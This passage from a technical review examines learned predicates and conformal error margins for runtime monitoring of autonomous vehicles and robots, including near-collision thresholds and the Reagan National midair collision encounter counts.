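For "in the same lane", P ranged from 0.1935 to 0.9933 when the predicate was true. If two cars share a lane now and do so in 60% of the sampled futures, the score is (0.60 − 0.1935)/(0.9933 − 0.1935) ≈ 0.51.

Simulating 1,000 futures for every predicate is too slow for a moving car, and the other vehicles' future movements are unknown during driving. Lin and colleagues therefore computed the scores in advance and trained a Gaussian process to reproduce them. Gaussian process regression predicts a value for a new situation from stored examples, weighting similar ones more heavily, and also returns a standard deviation that grows where examples are scarce. The inputs describe only the present moment: the vehicles' sizes, positions and speeds, their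 distances to the lane and road edges, and whether the predicate holds now. With up to 12,500 examples per predicate, each prediction took less than 5 milliseconds.

If the predicted score has the wrong sign, the method replaces it with approximately zero. The sign is therefore always right, provided that the program receives the predicate's correct current truth value. The motorway recordings meet this condition because a drone measured every vehicle's position. With a camera on the car, the current truth value is an estimate, and a wrong estimate gives the score the wrong sign. Lin and colleagues report near-perfect classification (an average F1 score of 0.9999, even without the correction), but the correct truth value was among the inputs, so this result provides little evidence about learned perception.

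The slope condition fails at the boundary between true and false, where it matters most. If two cars only just share a lane, and half of the sampled futures keep them in it, the score is (0.5 − 0.1935)/0.7998 ≈ 0.38. If they only just fail to share a lane, and half of the futures keep them apart, the score is about −0.54, because P ranges from 0 to 0.9286 on the false side. A few centimetres can thus move the score by 0.92. Lin and colleagues require smoothness everywhere except at this boundary. This is reasonable for a planner, but it means a monitor cannot convert an error in position into an error in the score.

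They tested the score in a planner on 100 randomly selected scenes from highD, a collection of traffic recordings from German motorways. For each scene, the planner generated many trajectories and chose one by weighing ordinary driving criteria against the robustness of three rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake without reason, and obey the speed limit. With the learned score, 88.23% of the planned trajectories were more robust than the human driver's, compared with 53.95% with handwritten distances.

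Each planner was compared with the human driver on the score it was optimising, so those percentages are not on a common scale. The average improvement over the human was also similar, at 51.84% and 48.08%. The test shows that the learned score guides a planner well, but it was not designed to show whether a score of 0.5 leaves twice as much room for error as a score of 0.25.

Later work in this line also uses the scores mainly to rank options. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) extends the method to intersections, where the sampling must cover all the lanes a car might take and the inputs include the distance to the stop line. When a planned trajectory breaks a rule, the repair program looks for a part of the rule whose truth value it could change. It tries the parts with the smallest absolute scores first, assuming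 that these are the easiest to change. If a score is misleading, the repair takes longer, but the program still checks whether the repaired trajectory obeys the rule.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, train a network using the robustness of traffic rules as the reward. The network's output is a step further removed from physical units, and a motion planner uses it directly as its cost.

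### Latent safety scores that vary smoothly

Simulating futures in this way requires a program that can evaluate the predicate exactly in each future. For the open bag, we have only images and yes-or-no labels. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) start from such labels and try to train a score that changes gradually as the robot approaches a failure.

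Their score ℓ takes a latent state and should be positive when nothing has failed yet. They call it a margin function, although in the terms of signal temporal logic it is a predicate function. From ℓ, a second network learns a safety value V for each state, defined (apart from a discount on the distant future) by

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), the largest V(s′) over the next states s′ that the robot can reach}.

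V is the lowest score the robot will encounter from now on if it always acts as safely as possible, so it equals the robustness value of "always ℓ ≥ 0" on the best available trajectory.

The simplest way to use V is to switch to a cautious backup controller when V gets too low. A control barrier function allows a gentler filter, which limits how fast V may fall. If V must keep at least 90% of its value at each step, for example, a robot at V = 0.4 may take only actions that leave V at 0.36 or more. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the robot's usual controller proposed. This filter works only if V falls gradually.

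A classifier's score is a poor measure of distance to failure. The earlier training method penalised safe images that scored below 0.75 and failures that scored above −0.75. (The published formula has a minimum where it needs a maximum.) This training does not encourage intermediate values, so the score stays high almost until the failure and then drops. In a simulation of a car steering around two obstacles, V gave all the sampled actions similarly high values, which left the filter no basis for choosing between them. With a smooth score, about half of the actions were rated less safe.

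Nakamura and colleagues also bound the slope of V. If L is the slope bound of ℓ, one step of motion multiplies the difference between two states by at most M, and γ is the discount factor, then the slope of V is at most

L · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γM)}, provided that γM is below 1.

The paper concludes that a smooth V requires a smooth ℓ, but an upper bound proves only that a smooth ℓ is sufficient. The condition on M is also demanding. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, M must stay below about 1.005, so two nearby states may move apart by at most half a percent per step. The paper acknowledges that contact between objects can break this assumption and that nobody knows whether latent spaces satisfy it.

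The new training method combines three terms.

- The first raises the average score of safe states and lowers that of failures.
- The second, a gradient penalty, takes random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and pushes the slope of ℓ there towards a small chosen value.
- The third penalises scores with the wrong sign. It is necessary because adding a constant to every score would leave the first two terms unchanged, so they cannot determine where zero lies.

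The labels are the same as before. In a separate change, V is also trained on the actions the robot's ordinary controller would take, so that it is accurate for those as well as for cautious ones.

In 100 simulated drives, the gradient penalty cut the largest change in ℓ over a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17. The F1 score stayed about the same, at 0.991 compared with 0.981. F1 was computed with safe states as the positive class, which obscures a small increase in failures labelled safe, from 0.63% to 1.0% of all states. Only about 14% of states were failures, so the smooth score trained with the penalty missed roughly 7% of failures, and the classifier trained without it missed roughly 5%.

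A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Across 60 trials from three starting positions, the unfiltered controller succeeded in 38% and spilled in the rest. Every filter prevented all spills. The switching filter and the gentle filter without the gradient penalty also succeeded in only 38%, because the robot often failed to lift the bag. With the penalty, the gentle filter succeeded in 80%.

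The experiments are good evidence that smooth scores make better filters, but they don't establish an error bound. The labels fix only the sign of ℓ, so a learned value of 0.3 has no true value to be compared with. The penalty is also averaged over sampled points, so it makes steep slopes rare but doesn't rule them out. Nakamura and colleagues allow for learning errors by subtracting a constant chosen by hand, such as 0.2 in the simulation.

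An engineer who wants more than a hand-picked constant can measure how high the score gets in known failures and place the cut-off above nearly all of them. Another option is to estimate a physical quantity that tracks the failure, such as the tilt of the bag, instead of the score.

### Putting scores on one scale

Mixed units are again a problem when a formula combines a clearance in metres with a classifier score or a steering angle. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021) face this problem with the predicate "this vehicle is cutting in", which takes the minimum of a sideways distance and an angle. They divide each quantity by the largest value it could reasonably have, then clip the result to between −1 and 1. The divisors are 200 m for distance along the road, 20 m for sideways distance, 69.44 m/s for speed, 10.5 m/s² for acceleration and π radians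 for angles.

If a car is 0.3 m to one side and its heading differs by 0.2 radians, the minimum of the raw values is 0.2, from the heading. After rescaling, the sideways distance is 0.015 and the heading difference is 0.064, so the minimum now comes from the sideways distance.

The error bounds must be converted the same way. Dividing a predicate function by a constant divides its error bound by that constant, and clipping never increases an error. But rescaling by range can make the more accurate sensor look like the less accurate one. Suppose distance along the road has a range of 200 m and is accurate to 0.5 m, while sideways distance has a range of 20 m and is accurate to 0.1 m. The rescaled errors are 0.5/200 = 0.0025 and 0.1/20 = 0.005. A monitor that applies the larger error to both uses a margin of 0.005 × 200 = 1 m along the road, twice the actual error bound. Separate margins avoid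 this, as does dividing each quantity by its own error bound instead of by its range.

Rescaling also cannot make a score more informative. Lin and colleagues criticise the handwritten same-lane score because its large constant squeezes nearly all values towards zero. Over 1,000 situations it covered 0.47 of a possible range of 2, while their own score covered 1.96. A wider range helps when a planner weighs one score against another, but it makes no difference to a safety verdict because the error grows by the same factor.

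Rescaling can even hide how uninformative a score is. In Lin and colleagues' data, the share P ranged only from 0.3870 to 0.4154 when a vehicle was braking abruptly. Rescaling spreads this range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 in P becomes an error of 0.35 in the score. When the vehicle was not braking abruptly, P ranged from 0.2619 to 0.5794, and the same error becomes 0.03. A single error bound for the rescaled score would therefore be either far too cautious when the vehicle is not braking abruptly or unsafe when it is.

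A curved rescaling, such as an S-shaped function, makes errors non-uniform even on one side of zero. The reliable method is to convert both ends of the error interval. In the running example, an increasing function that maps zero to zero turns the interval from −0.1 to 0.9 m into one that still contains zero, so the verdict correctly remains undecided.

A planner that compares whole rules can sometimes do without a common scale. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, note that weights for combining rules are hard to tune because they depend heavily on the situation and often require normalisation. They rank the rules by priority instead. The planner chooses the plan that does best on the most important rule and uses lower rules only to break ties. Because real-valued scores almost never tie exactly, it first rounds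 them to a limited number of levels. With learned predicates, the levels should be at least as coarse as the error in the score, or noise in the top rule will often determine which plan is chosen.

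## Drawing the line for vague notions such as near-collision

A near-collision has no exact boundary, unlike a collision, which happens when the gap between two objects reaches zero. If a car that misses a cyclist by 20 cm has nearly hit them, so has a car that misses by 21 cm, and enough steps of this kind would make a pass at 20 m a near-collision too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Better measurement doesn't help, since two people can agree on the distance and still disagree about whether it was a near-collision. A predicate still needs a threshold, so someone has to choose what to measure and then where to set the threshold.

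### Five measures and their thresholds

*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026) describes 43 measures of how dangerous a traffic encounter is. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace most such measures to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers wanted an alternative to waiting for crash data. The table gives five common measures, with thresholds that Westhofen collected from research and, in the first two rows, traffic rules.

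| Measure | Formula | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | gap to the other road user | 50 m to the vehicle in front (fines) |
| Time headway | gap ÷ own speed | Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines below 0.9 s; Sweden 3 s and 1 s; Austria 2 s and 0.4 s |
| Time to collision | gap ÷ closing speed | critical below 1, 1.22, 1.5 or 3 s, depending on the study |
| Post-encroachment time | time the second road user enters a shared area − time the first one leaves it | critical below 1 or 1.5 s; normal above 2 s |
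| Required braking | closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | below 1 m/s² an adjustment, below 2 a reaction, below 4 a considerable one, below 6 a heavy one |

The formulas for headway and time to collision assume that speeds stay constant. The braking formula assumes that only the vehicle in front keeps its speed. The braking bands come from a slightly more general version of that formula, which first subtracts a safety distance from the gap.

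These measures can rank the same encounters differently. Suppose one car follows another in three situations.

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.5 m/s | 10 s | 0.025 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.67 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² |

The second situation is the worst by distance and the third is the mildest, but they have the same time to collision. The third requires braking ten times as hard as the second, and many drivers would call it the only emergency of the three.

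Time to collision can miss near-collisions where paths cross. If a cyclist leaves a junction 0.8 s before a car reaches the same spot, they were never on course to collide, so the time to collision is infinite. The post-encroachment time is 0.8 s, which is critical by either published threshold. Cheng and colleagues describe time to collision as useful for rear-end risks but limited for the sideways conflicts that are common in cities. Westhofen notes that post-encroachment time can also miss a near-collision, because a driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash may then need several seconds to get moving again, making the measured gap look comfortable.

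Post-encroachment time also enters a formula differently from the other four. Let p mean that a pedestrian is in the shared area and c that the car is in it. The rule that the car must wait at least 1.5 s after the pedestrian leaves is then G(p → G[0,1.5] ¬c), with a second clause for the case where the car goes first. Timing errors matter more than distance errors here because the 1.5 s is part of a time window, not a predicate function.

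### Close encounters near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published two counts of earlier close encounters between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes there in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), and a third in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). All three cover October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures.

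| Horizontal separation below | Vertical separation below | Encounters | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) | 400 ft (122 m) | 15,214 | 390.1 |
| 600 ft (183 m) | 400 ft (122 m) | 210 | 5.4 |
| 1,500 ft (457 m) | 200 ft (61 m) | 85 | 2.2 |

The widest definition gives 179 times as many encounters as the last one, or 1.6% of all operations compared with 0.009% (the final report gives the second figure as 0.004%, which doesn't match its own counts). Each of the last two rows includes encounters that the other excludes. Two aircraft 500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft vertically count only towards the 210, while two that are 1,200 ft apart horizontally and 100 ft vertically count only towards the 85.

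The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had no standard way of defining or tracking these encounters. But it does define a near-midair collision as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 ft of each other, or in which a crew member reports a collision hazard. One analysis of flight tracks found 348 encounters within 500 ft on two helicopter routes near the airport between January 2018 and February 2025. The FAA's public database of near-midair collisions has only 30 records for the area, from January 1987 to March 2021. The database covers a period almost five times as long, so the difference in dates can hardly explain its lower count.

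The collision-warning system on airliners uses another rule. During a descent below 900 ft, it alerts the pilots when another aircraft is about 20 seconds from its closest approach or 0.3 nautical miles away, whichever happens first. The distance limit helps detect aircraft on nearly parallel courses, which can drift very close together while the calculated time to closest approach stays long. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the airport set off 5,328 of these alerts and 78 of the more urgent instructions to climb or descend. But the system does not issue these instructions below 900 ft on descent, and the collision happened at about 300 ft.

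The NTSB's list of causes for the collision begins with a helicopter route that ran close to a runway approach, and with the FAA's failure to review its routes and the available data regularly. A badly chosen threshold was not to blame, since nobody was routinely counting encounters in the position data under any definition. Such monitoring does need a definition, however, and on its page *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB recommends that the FAA create an objective one, along with a public database of the encounters that meet it.

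### How the choice of measure affects the error

Two measures can define the same boundary and still differ in how much sensor error affects their values. Suppose a robot's estimated distance from a person is 10 m and its estimated closing speed is 2 m/s, with errors of up to 0.3 m and 0.5 m/s. The estimated time to collision is 5 s, but the true value can be anything from 9.7/2.5 ≈ 3.9 s to 10.3/1.5 ≈ 6.9 s.

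That range widens quickly as the robot slows down. An error in closing speed changes the time to collision by roughly gap/(closing speed)² times the error. For a 10 m gap, this factor is 2.5 at 2 m/s and 40 at 0.5 m/s, and it grows without limit as the closing speed approaches zero.

A rule of "at least 1.5 s to collision" doesn't need the division. As long as the two are approaching, gap ÷ closing speed is at least 1.5 exactly when

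h = gap − 1.5 s × closing speed

is at least zero. This h is the gap that would be left after 1.5 s at the present closing speed. Its error is at most 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.05 m, whatever the gap and speed.

| Closing speed, at a gap of 10 m | Possible time to collision | Possible h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 3.9 to 6.9 s | 5.95 to 8.05 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 8.8 to 103 s | 8.05 to 10.15 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 9.7 s to infinity | 8.2 to 10.3 m |

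The subtraction also correctly handles objects that are moving apart. Their closing speed is negative, which makes h larger than the gap. The division gives a negative time, which a program would count as less than 1.5 s unless it checked the sign.

A monitor that divides separate intervals for gap and speed reaches the same verdict as one that uses h, because 9.7/2.5 ≥ 1.5 exactly when 9.7 − 1.5 × 2.5 ≥ 0. Time to collision becomes a problem when an engineer wants a single error bound for the predicate, because in theory no finite bound exists. Held-out data would give a finite bound, but slow, harmless encounters would produce the largest errors, and a margin of 20 s is useless with a threshold of 1.5 s.

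The same approach works for required braking. The rule closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) ≤ 4 m/s² becomes gap − closing speed²/8 ≥ 0, if the closing speed of objects that are moving apart is set to zero. The error still grows with speed. Each extra metre per second of closing speed lowers the margin by about 0.5 m at 2 m/s and 5 m at 20 m/s. But the error stays finite for any vehicle with a top speed, whereas the original quotient grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

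### Choosing the number

Crash records would be the most direct evidence for a threshold. An analyst could look for the value below which encounters end in crashes unusually often, but this is difficult because crashes are rare. In an early comparison that Westhofen cites, post-encroachment time correlated most strongly with a site's collision history, but even that correlation was not statistically significant.

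Extreme value methods try to compensate for the shortage of crash data. They put near misses and crashes on the same scale, with a crash at zero, so an analyst can fit a distribution to the smallest observed values and extend it to zero. The distribution fits only values far enough into the tail, and the point where it begins to fit is a candidate for the near-collision threshold. *Defining Traffic Conflict in Nonlane-Based Traffic Conditions* takes this approach for low- and middle-income countries, where reliable crash data are usually unavailable. The method assumes that near misses and crashes have the same causes, which is doubtful when, for example, a driver never looks up.

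Even plentiful crash data would produce a curve with no obvious place to draw the line. Westhofen quotes a formula for the chance that a two-vehicle collision is fatal, (Δv/31.74)⁴, where Δv is a vehicle's change of speed in metres per second. It gives 1% at 10 m/s and 16% at 20 m/s. The probability rises smoothly in between, so somebody has to decide what level is acceptable.

Another option is to ask people which encounters were too close. The encounters they pick can vary widely on any one measure. Westhofen mentions a case study in which people had labelled scenarios as critical, and a measure of how severe the crash would have been had an average of 3.19 m/s, plus or minus 3.7. Labels also depend on who chooses to report. Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near Reagan National between February 2020 and October 2024 (the radar count is the same by coincidence).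 The army's voluntary near-miss reporting system had no entries for the area over roughly the same period.

Given labelled recordings, an engineer can write the formula with an unknown constant, such as τ in G(gap − τ × closing speed ≥ 0), and fit it. A recording satisfies this formula exactly when τ is no larger than the shortest time to collision in that recording. Suppose three recordings labelled as near-collisions have shortest times of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 s, and three labelled as acceptable have 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1 s. Any τ above 1.4 and up to 1.9 s then agrees with all six labels. The midpoint, 1.65 s, is a natural choice, but 1.5 and 1.8 s fit the examples equally well. If somebody adds a near-collision at 2.2 s, no τ fits every label, and the engineer has to either miss that near-collision or flag the acceptable recording at 1.9 s.

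With two unknowns, the examples must also vary enough to determine both. Suppose the template becomes G(gap − d − τ × closing speed ≥ 0), and every recording has a closing speed of about 1 m/s. If the labeled boundary is at a gap of 3 m, then d = 3 m with τ = 0 fits as well as d = 0 with τ = 3 s. But at a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the first rule holds with a margin of 2 m, while the second fails by 7 m.

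Fitting d to learned readings also ties the threshold to the sensor. If the camera overstated every gap by 0.5 m in the labelled recordings, the fitted d will be 0.5 m too high, which cancels the bias while that camera is in use. Once a better camera replaces it, the threshold will be wrong, and the formula won't show why. Labelling from the recordings but fitting d to reference measurements avoids this.

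### Cut-offs between images

Sometimes an engineer has no gap or speed to measure, only images of what they have in mind. Embedding Temporal Logic, the system of Kapoor and colleagues from the first section, puts a cut-off ε on the embedding distance between the current image and the nearest reference image. Adding a reference image can therefore only enlarge the set of scenes that qualify, so the engineer draws the line by choosing both the images and ε.

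Kapoor and colleagues compare two ways of setting ε from recordings with a correct label for every frame. The first tries each observed distance as the cut-off and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count correct detections, false detections and misses. The F1 score weights misses and false detections equally.

The second uses conformal calibration. Each calibration recording's score is the largest embedding distance among the frames where the predicate is true, because any smaller cut-off would miss at least one of those frames. The usual rank rule then gives ε from these scores. With probability at least 1 − α, the monitor detects every true frame in a new, exchangeable recording. This guarantee covers whole recordings, so it is much stronger than a guarantee of catching 90% of frames. However, it requires every calibration recording to contain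 the event at least once.

The tests used α = 0.1. The simulated car tests used 40 of 100 recordings for calibration and the other 60 for testing. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of true frames that the monitor detected. The last two rows come from a simulated robot arm.

| Event | Best-F1 precision | Best-F1 recall | Conformal precision | Conformal recall |
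|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches a goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Car enters a zone to avoid | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Arm grasps an object | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.883 |
| Arm places an object | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.916 |

Kapoor and colleagues emphasise the first row, where recall rose by ten points. They write on their project page that precision was maintained, but it fell by eight points. Recall fell in the other three rows. The conformal method targets a chosen miss rate, so its cut-off can be looser or tighter than the one that gives the best F1.

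Whether higher recall makes a verdict more cautious depends on the rule. For "avoid the zone", a missed frame hides a violation, so safety depends on recall, and the conformal threshold had slightly lower recall there. For "reach the goal", the dangerous mistake is to report success too early, and the looser cut-off raised the share of wrong "reached" frames from 13% to 21%. An engineer who wants a cautious verdict on a "reach" rule should calibrate on the frames where the goal has *not* been reached, and tighten ε until it excludes nearly all of them.

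The method compares well with alternatives as a detector. On three simulated manipulation tasks, its average F1 was 0.817 with the best-F1 cut-off and 0.789 with the conformal one. Two other embedding-based monitors scored 0.790 and 0.751. The hardest task was sorting blocks into matching boxes, where no method scored above 0.6. On five recordings of real robots, the average F1 was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The monitor got the order of the steps right in four of the five recordings and failed on the other, whose phases the encoder represented too similarly.

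Those real recordings came without labels, so Kapoor and colleagues derived labels from the gripper's readings. They counted the gripper as holding an object when its reading was above 0.5, and as having released one when the reading later fell below 0.15. The "ground truth" for this vague notion is thus another pair of thresholds, and readings between 0.15 and 0.5 meet neither condition.

### Moving the line after training

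A safety filter that looks ahead is expensive to train, and users may disagree about how close is too close. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, built a filter that takes a picture of the unwanted outcome while the robot is in use. Its score ℓ is minus the similarity between the current latent state and that picture, and a state counts as a failure when ℓ is at or below a cut-off δ. The filter then needs the safety value V from the previous section, the lowest score ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible. With a discount factor γ, V satisfies

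V(s) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ℓ(s), best expected V(s′)}.

They prove that δ can be chosen after training. Suppose we replace ℓ with ℓ − δ and try V − δ as the solution. The first term on the right falls by (1 − γ)δ. Both entries in the minimum fall by δ, so the second term falls by γδ. Both sides of the equation therefore fall by δ, so V − δ solves the new equation, and it is the only solution because γ is below 1. A filter trained without any cut-off can therefore compare V with δ later, and it will mark the same states as unsafe as a filter trained for that δ.

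The theorem requires V to be exact, which a trained network never is, and the change to subtract the same amount from every score. Moving a clearance rule from 1.0 m to 1.2 m meets the second condition, but moving a time-to-collision rule from 1.5 s to 3 s does not, because the score, gap − 1.5 s × closing speed, then falls by an amount that depends on the speed.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the first condition with a simulated car that had to keep away from a place shown in a picture. They labelled pairs of images as "too close" when the car's two positions were less than 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m apart, and calibrated a cut-off for each definition without retraining the filter. The car's closest approach averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 m, so its distance increased about as intended. But the car stayed out of the forbidden area in only 90.8%, 88.0% and 92.4% of runs, even though it could have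 stayed safe from every starting state. With a filter trained for one fixed area, it stayed out in 90.8% of runs.

The similarity measure needed its own training. The filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe when it used the world model's raw embeddings. Adding a layer trained to make similarity follow the distance between positions reduced this to 8%.

They also had a person steer a real robot arm to push sweets across a table. In 30 replayed attempts to push the sweets into a region shown in a picture, less than 2% of the distances fell below the limit. The adjustable filter also recognised a pictured spot between two regions that had dedicated filters, which those filters missed. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 made the arm keep farther away.

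These results are good evidence that a user can move the line easily, but weaker evidence about vague notions, because the labels came from measured positions. The experiments tested whether a cut-off on similarity can reproduce a known distance, and nobody asked people whether they would call the same scenes too close. The filter also works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data.

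### Degrees of truth and borderline cases

Fuzzy logic handles vague words by letting a statement be partly true. For example, "this is a near-collision" could be fully true when the time to collision is 1 s or less, fully false at 3 s or more, and partly true in between. Fuzzy logic usually takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", as robustness does, so degrees of truth are easy to confuse with robustness values.

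Suppose a robot is 4 m from a person and closing at 2 m/s, and a car is 40 m from another vehicle and closing at 20 m/s. Both have 2 s to collision, so "near-collision" is half true of each. With the line at 1.5 s, h is 4 − 3 = 1 m for the robot and 40 − 30 = 10 m for the car. If both sets of sensors can be wrong by 1.05 m, as before, the robot's verdict is undecided and the car's is safe. The degree of truth describes how well the word fits and doesn't depend on how good the sensors are, and only h, the distance to the line, can be compared with an error bound.

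A more cautious way to treat a vague word is to require safety under every reasonable threshold. Philosophers call this idea supervaluationism, which counts a vague statement as true if it is true under every reasonable way of making the word precise. The published thresholds for time to collision run from 1 to 3 s. A longer threshold is always harder to meet, so a robot that passes at 3 s passes at all of them. For the robot 10 m away and closing at 2 m/s, gap − 3 s × closing speed is 4 m, with an error of at most 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.8 m, so it is safe under every definition in the range. The robot 4 m away passes at 1 s and fails at 3 s, so it is a borderline case even with perfect sensors.

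Borderline and undecided verdicts call for different responses. A second camera can resolve an undecided verdict by showing whether the gap is 4 m or 3 m, but it can't resolve a borderline one, such as whether 2 s is too close. If a log records both as "unknown", engineers will look for sensor faults that don't exist.

The strictest threshold is no longer enough when a rule uses the vague word both to require an action and to forbid it. Suppose a robot must sound its horn in a near-collision and at no other time. At 2 s to collision, sounding the horn is wrong if the threshold is 1.5 s, and staying silent is wrong if it is 3 s. Neither action satisfies the rule under both thresholds, so the designer has to choose one threshold or rewrite the rule.

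One objection is that "reasonable" is vague too. If 3 s is a reasonable threshold, 3.1 s probably is too, so the sorites paradox recurs at the end of the range. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and adding a range of reasonable ranges only moves the problem up a level.

That seems right about the word, but a rule for robots doesn't have to capture the word exactly. In traffic law, for example, Sweden recommends a headway of 3 s and fines drivers below 1 s, so drivers in between fall short of the advice without breaking the law. Both numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but a legislature can defend or change them.

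An engineer can test how much the arbitrary choice of endpoints matters by moving each one slightly and re-running the monitor on old recordings. An endpoint's exact value is unimportant if hardly any verdicts change, but if many do, it needs as much justification as a single threshold would. Near Reagan National, reviewers would have had about 13 encounters a day to examine under the widest definition and about one every two weeks under the narrowest.

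## Choosing the size of the margin from data

The 0.5 m margin in the running example covers the error in a single clearance estimate with probability 90%. If the errors are independent, it covers all five at once with probability only 0.9⁵, about 59%, so a margin for the whole rule must be chosen using the five errors jointly.

### Four margins for the same rule

A bound that no error ever exceeds would make every definite verdict certain. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such worst-case bounds may require strong assumptions when a neural network processes the sensor data. They mention work on vision-based controllers whose noise bound was picked by hand, which rules out a formal guarantee.

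The alternatives use conformal calibration and accept a failure probability α. They differ in which errors they rank.

- **Separate quantiles.** The engineer ranks the errors of each reading separately and divides α among the readings. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so five readings get 2% each when α is 10%.
- **Largest error.** The engineer finds the largest of the five errors in each calibration episode and ranks those.
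- **Error in the final value.** The engineer computes the learned and true robustness values of the whole formula in each episode and ranks the differences.

The table gives their sizes when calibration data is plentiful and errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.39 m. The 90% bound on one reading is then 0.5 m.

| Margin | What it covers | Independent errors | One error shared by all five readings |
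|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | every reading, with certainty | no finite bound | no finite bound |
| Separate quantiles | all five readings, with probability 90% | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| Largest error | all five readings, with probability 90% | 0.79 m | 0.50 m |
| Error in the final value | the value of this rule, with probability 90% | at most 0.50 m | 0.50 m |

The union bound allows for each reading to fail in a different episode. This is nearly accurate for independent errors, so the correction adds only 1 cm to the margin here. The correction makes the margin larger than necessary when errors occur together, as they tend to in successive frames of a video.

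The last margin is small because "always" takes a minimum, and the learned minimum can't exceed the learned value at the step where the robot was truly closest. The rule's value is therefore too high by at most the error in that one reading, however long the window is. The small margin assumes that readings at the closest step are no worse than the others. For "eventually", the maximum may come from whichever reading is most inflated, so the margin can approach the one for the largest error.

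*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares separate quantiles for each step with a single quantile of the error in the final value. A network predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16, which had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. Splitting α = 5% equally across the steps leaves 0.025% for each, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. There were 5,680, and with that number the rank rule selects the largest error at every step. Neither method gave a false "safe" verdict in 100 test flights, but separate quantiles produced visibly lower robustness estimates. The bound on the final value held in 96 of the flights, close to the intended 95%.

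Their second test used a simulated car and only 200 calibration drives, which is enough to compute a separate quantile for each step over at most 10 steps. So they tested only the bound on the final value. For a lane-keeping rule, it held in 95 of 100 drives with each of two controllers.

Separate quantiles have the advantage of showing which predicate is at risk and when. They also remain valid if the formula changes, while a margin on the final value must be recalibrated. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* keeps the error in the final value as its score and widens the quantile to allow for changed conditions, which the next section discusses.

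Predictions usually get worse with time, so ranking the largest error would let the last step set the margin for the first, where a smaller margin would be enough. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) multiply each step's error by a weight before taking the maximum. If C is the resulting bound and step t has weight wₜ, the margin at that step is C/wₜ, so a small weight gives an unreliable step a wide margin. They choose the weights on one set of recordings and calibrate C on another, because weights fitted to the calibration errors would make those errors look smaller than new ones.

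Error may depend more on the situation than on the time step. Geng and colleagues note that images blur at high speed and laser beams reflect badly at certain angles. They divide the possible states into regions and calibrate a margin for each. In tests on a simulated car on a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave smaller sets of reachable states than time-based margins did. A monitor that can't determine which region the system is in would have to use the widest margin of all the regions it might be in.

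### Two monitors that read images

A margin on the final value is tight but applies to only one formula, and operators often change their requirements after deployment. Hoxha and colleagues therefore wanted a monitor they could train and calibrate once and use for many formulas. They built two, both using the image encoder described in the first section.

The present-value monitor (their "rolling" monitor) estimates the seven predicate functions at the current step and stores the results. To evaluate a rule, it subtracts a margin from the stored values and then combines them over time. Its windows reach back up to 16 steps, so it keeps 7 × 17 = 119 numbers.

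The clause monitor (the paper's "semantic-basis" monitor) estimates the robustness of whole temporal clauses. Each of the 70 clauses applies "always" or "eventually" to one of seven predicates over one of five windows. An example is "the front was clear at each of the last 16 steps". The network must estimate the minimum over time from the images, and the monitor then subtracts the margin.

The 70 clause values are enough to evaluate any formula that joins these clauses with "and" and "or". Hoxha and colleagues prove that any summary sufficient to evaluate all these formulas must determine every clause value, because each clause is itself one of the formulas. The present-value monitor covers more formulas, including nested ones, and its network has an easier task because it does not have to estimate a minimum over time.

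### One calibration for every formula

The calibration works as follows for either monitor, with "output" meaning a clause value or a stored predicate value.

1. For each output, compute how far the estimate exceeds the true value, counting underestimates as zero.
2. Divide each result by a scale typical of that output, and take the largest.
3. Rank these largest errors across the calibration episodes and choose the bound C by the usual rule.
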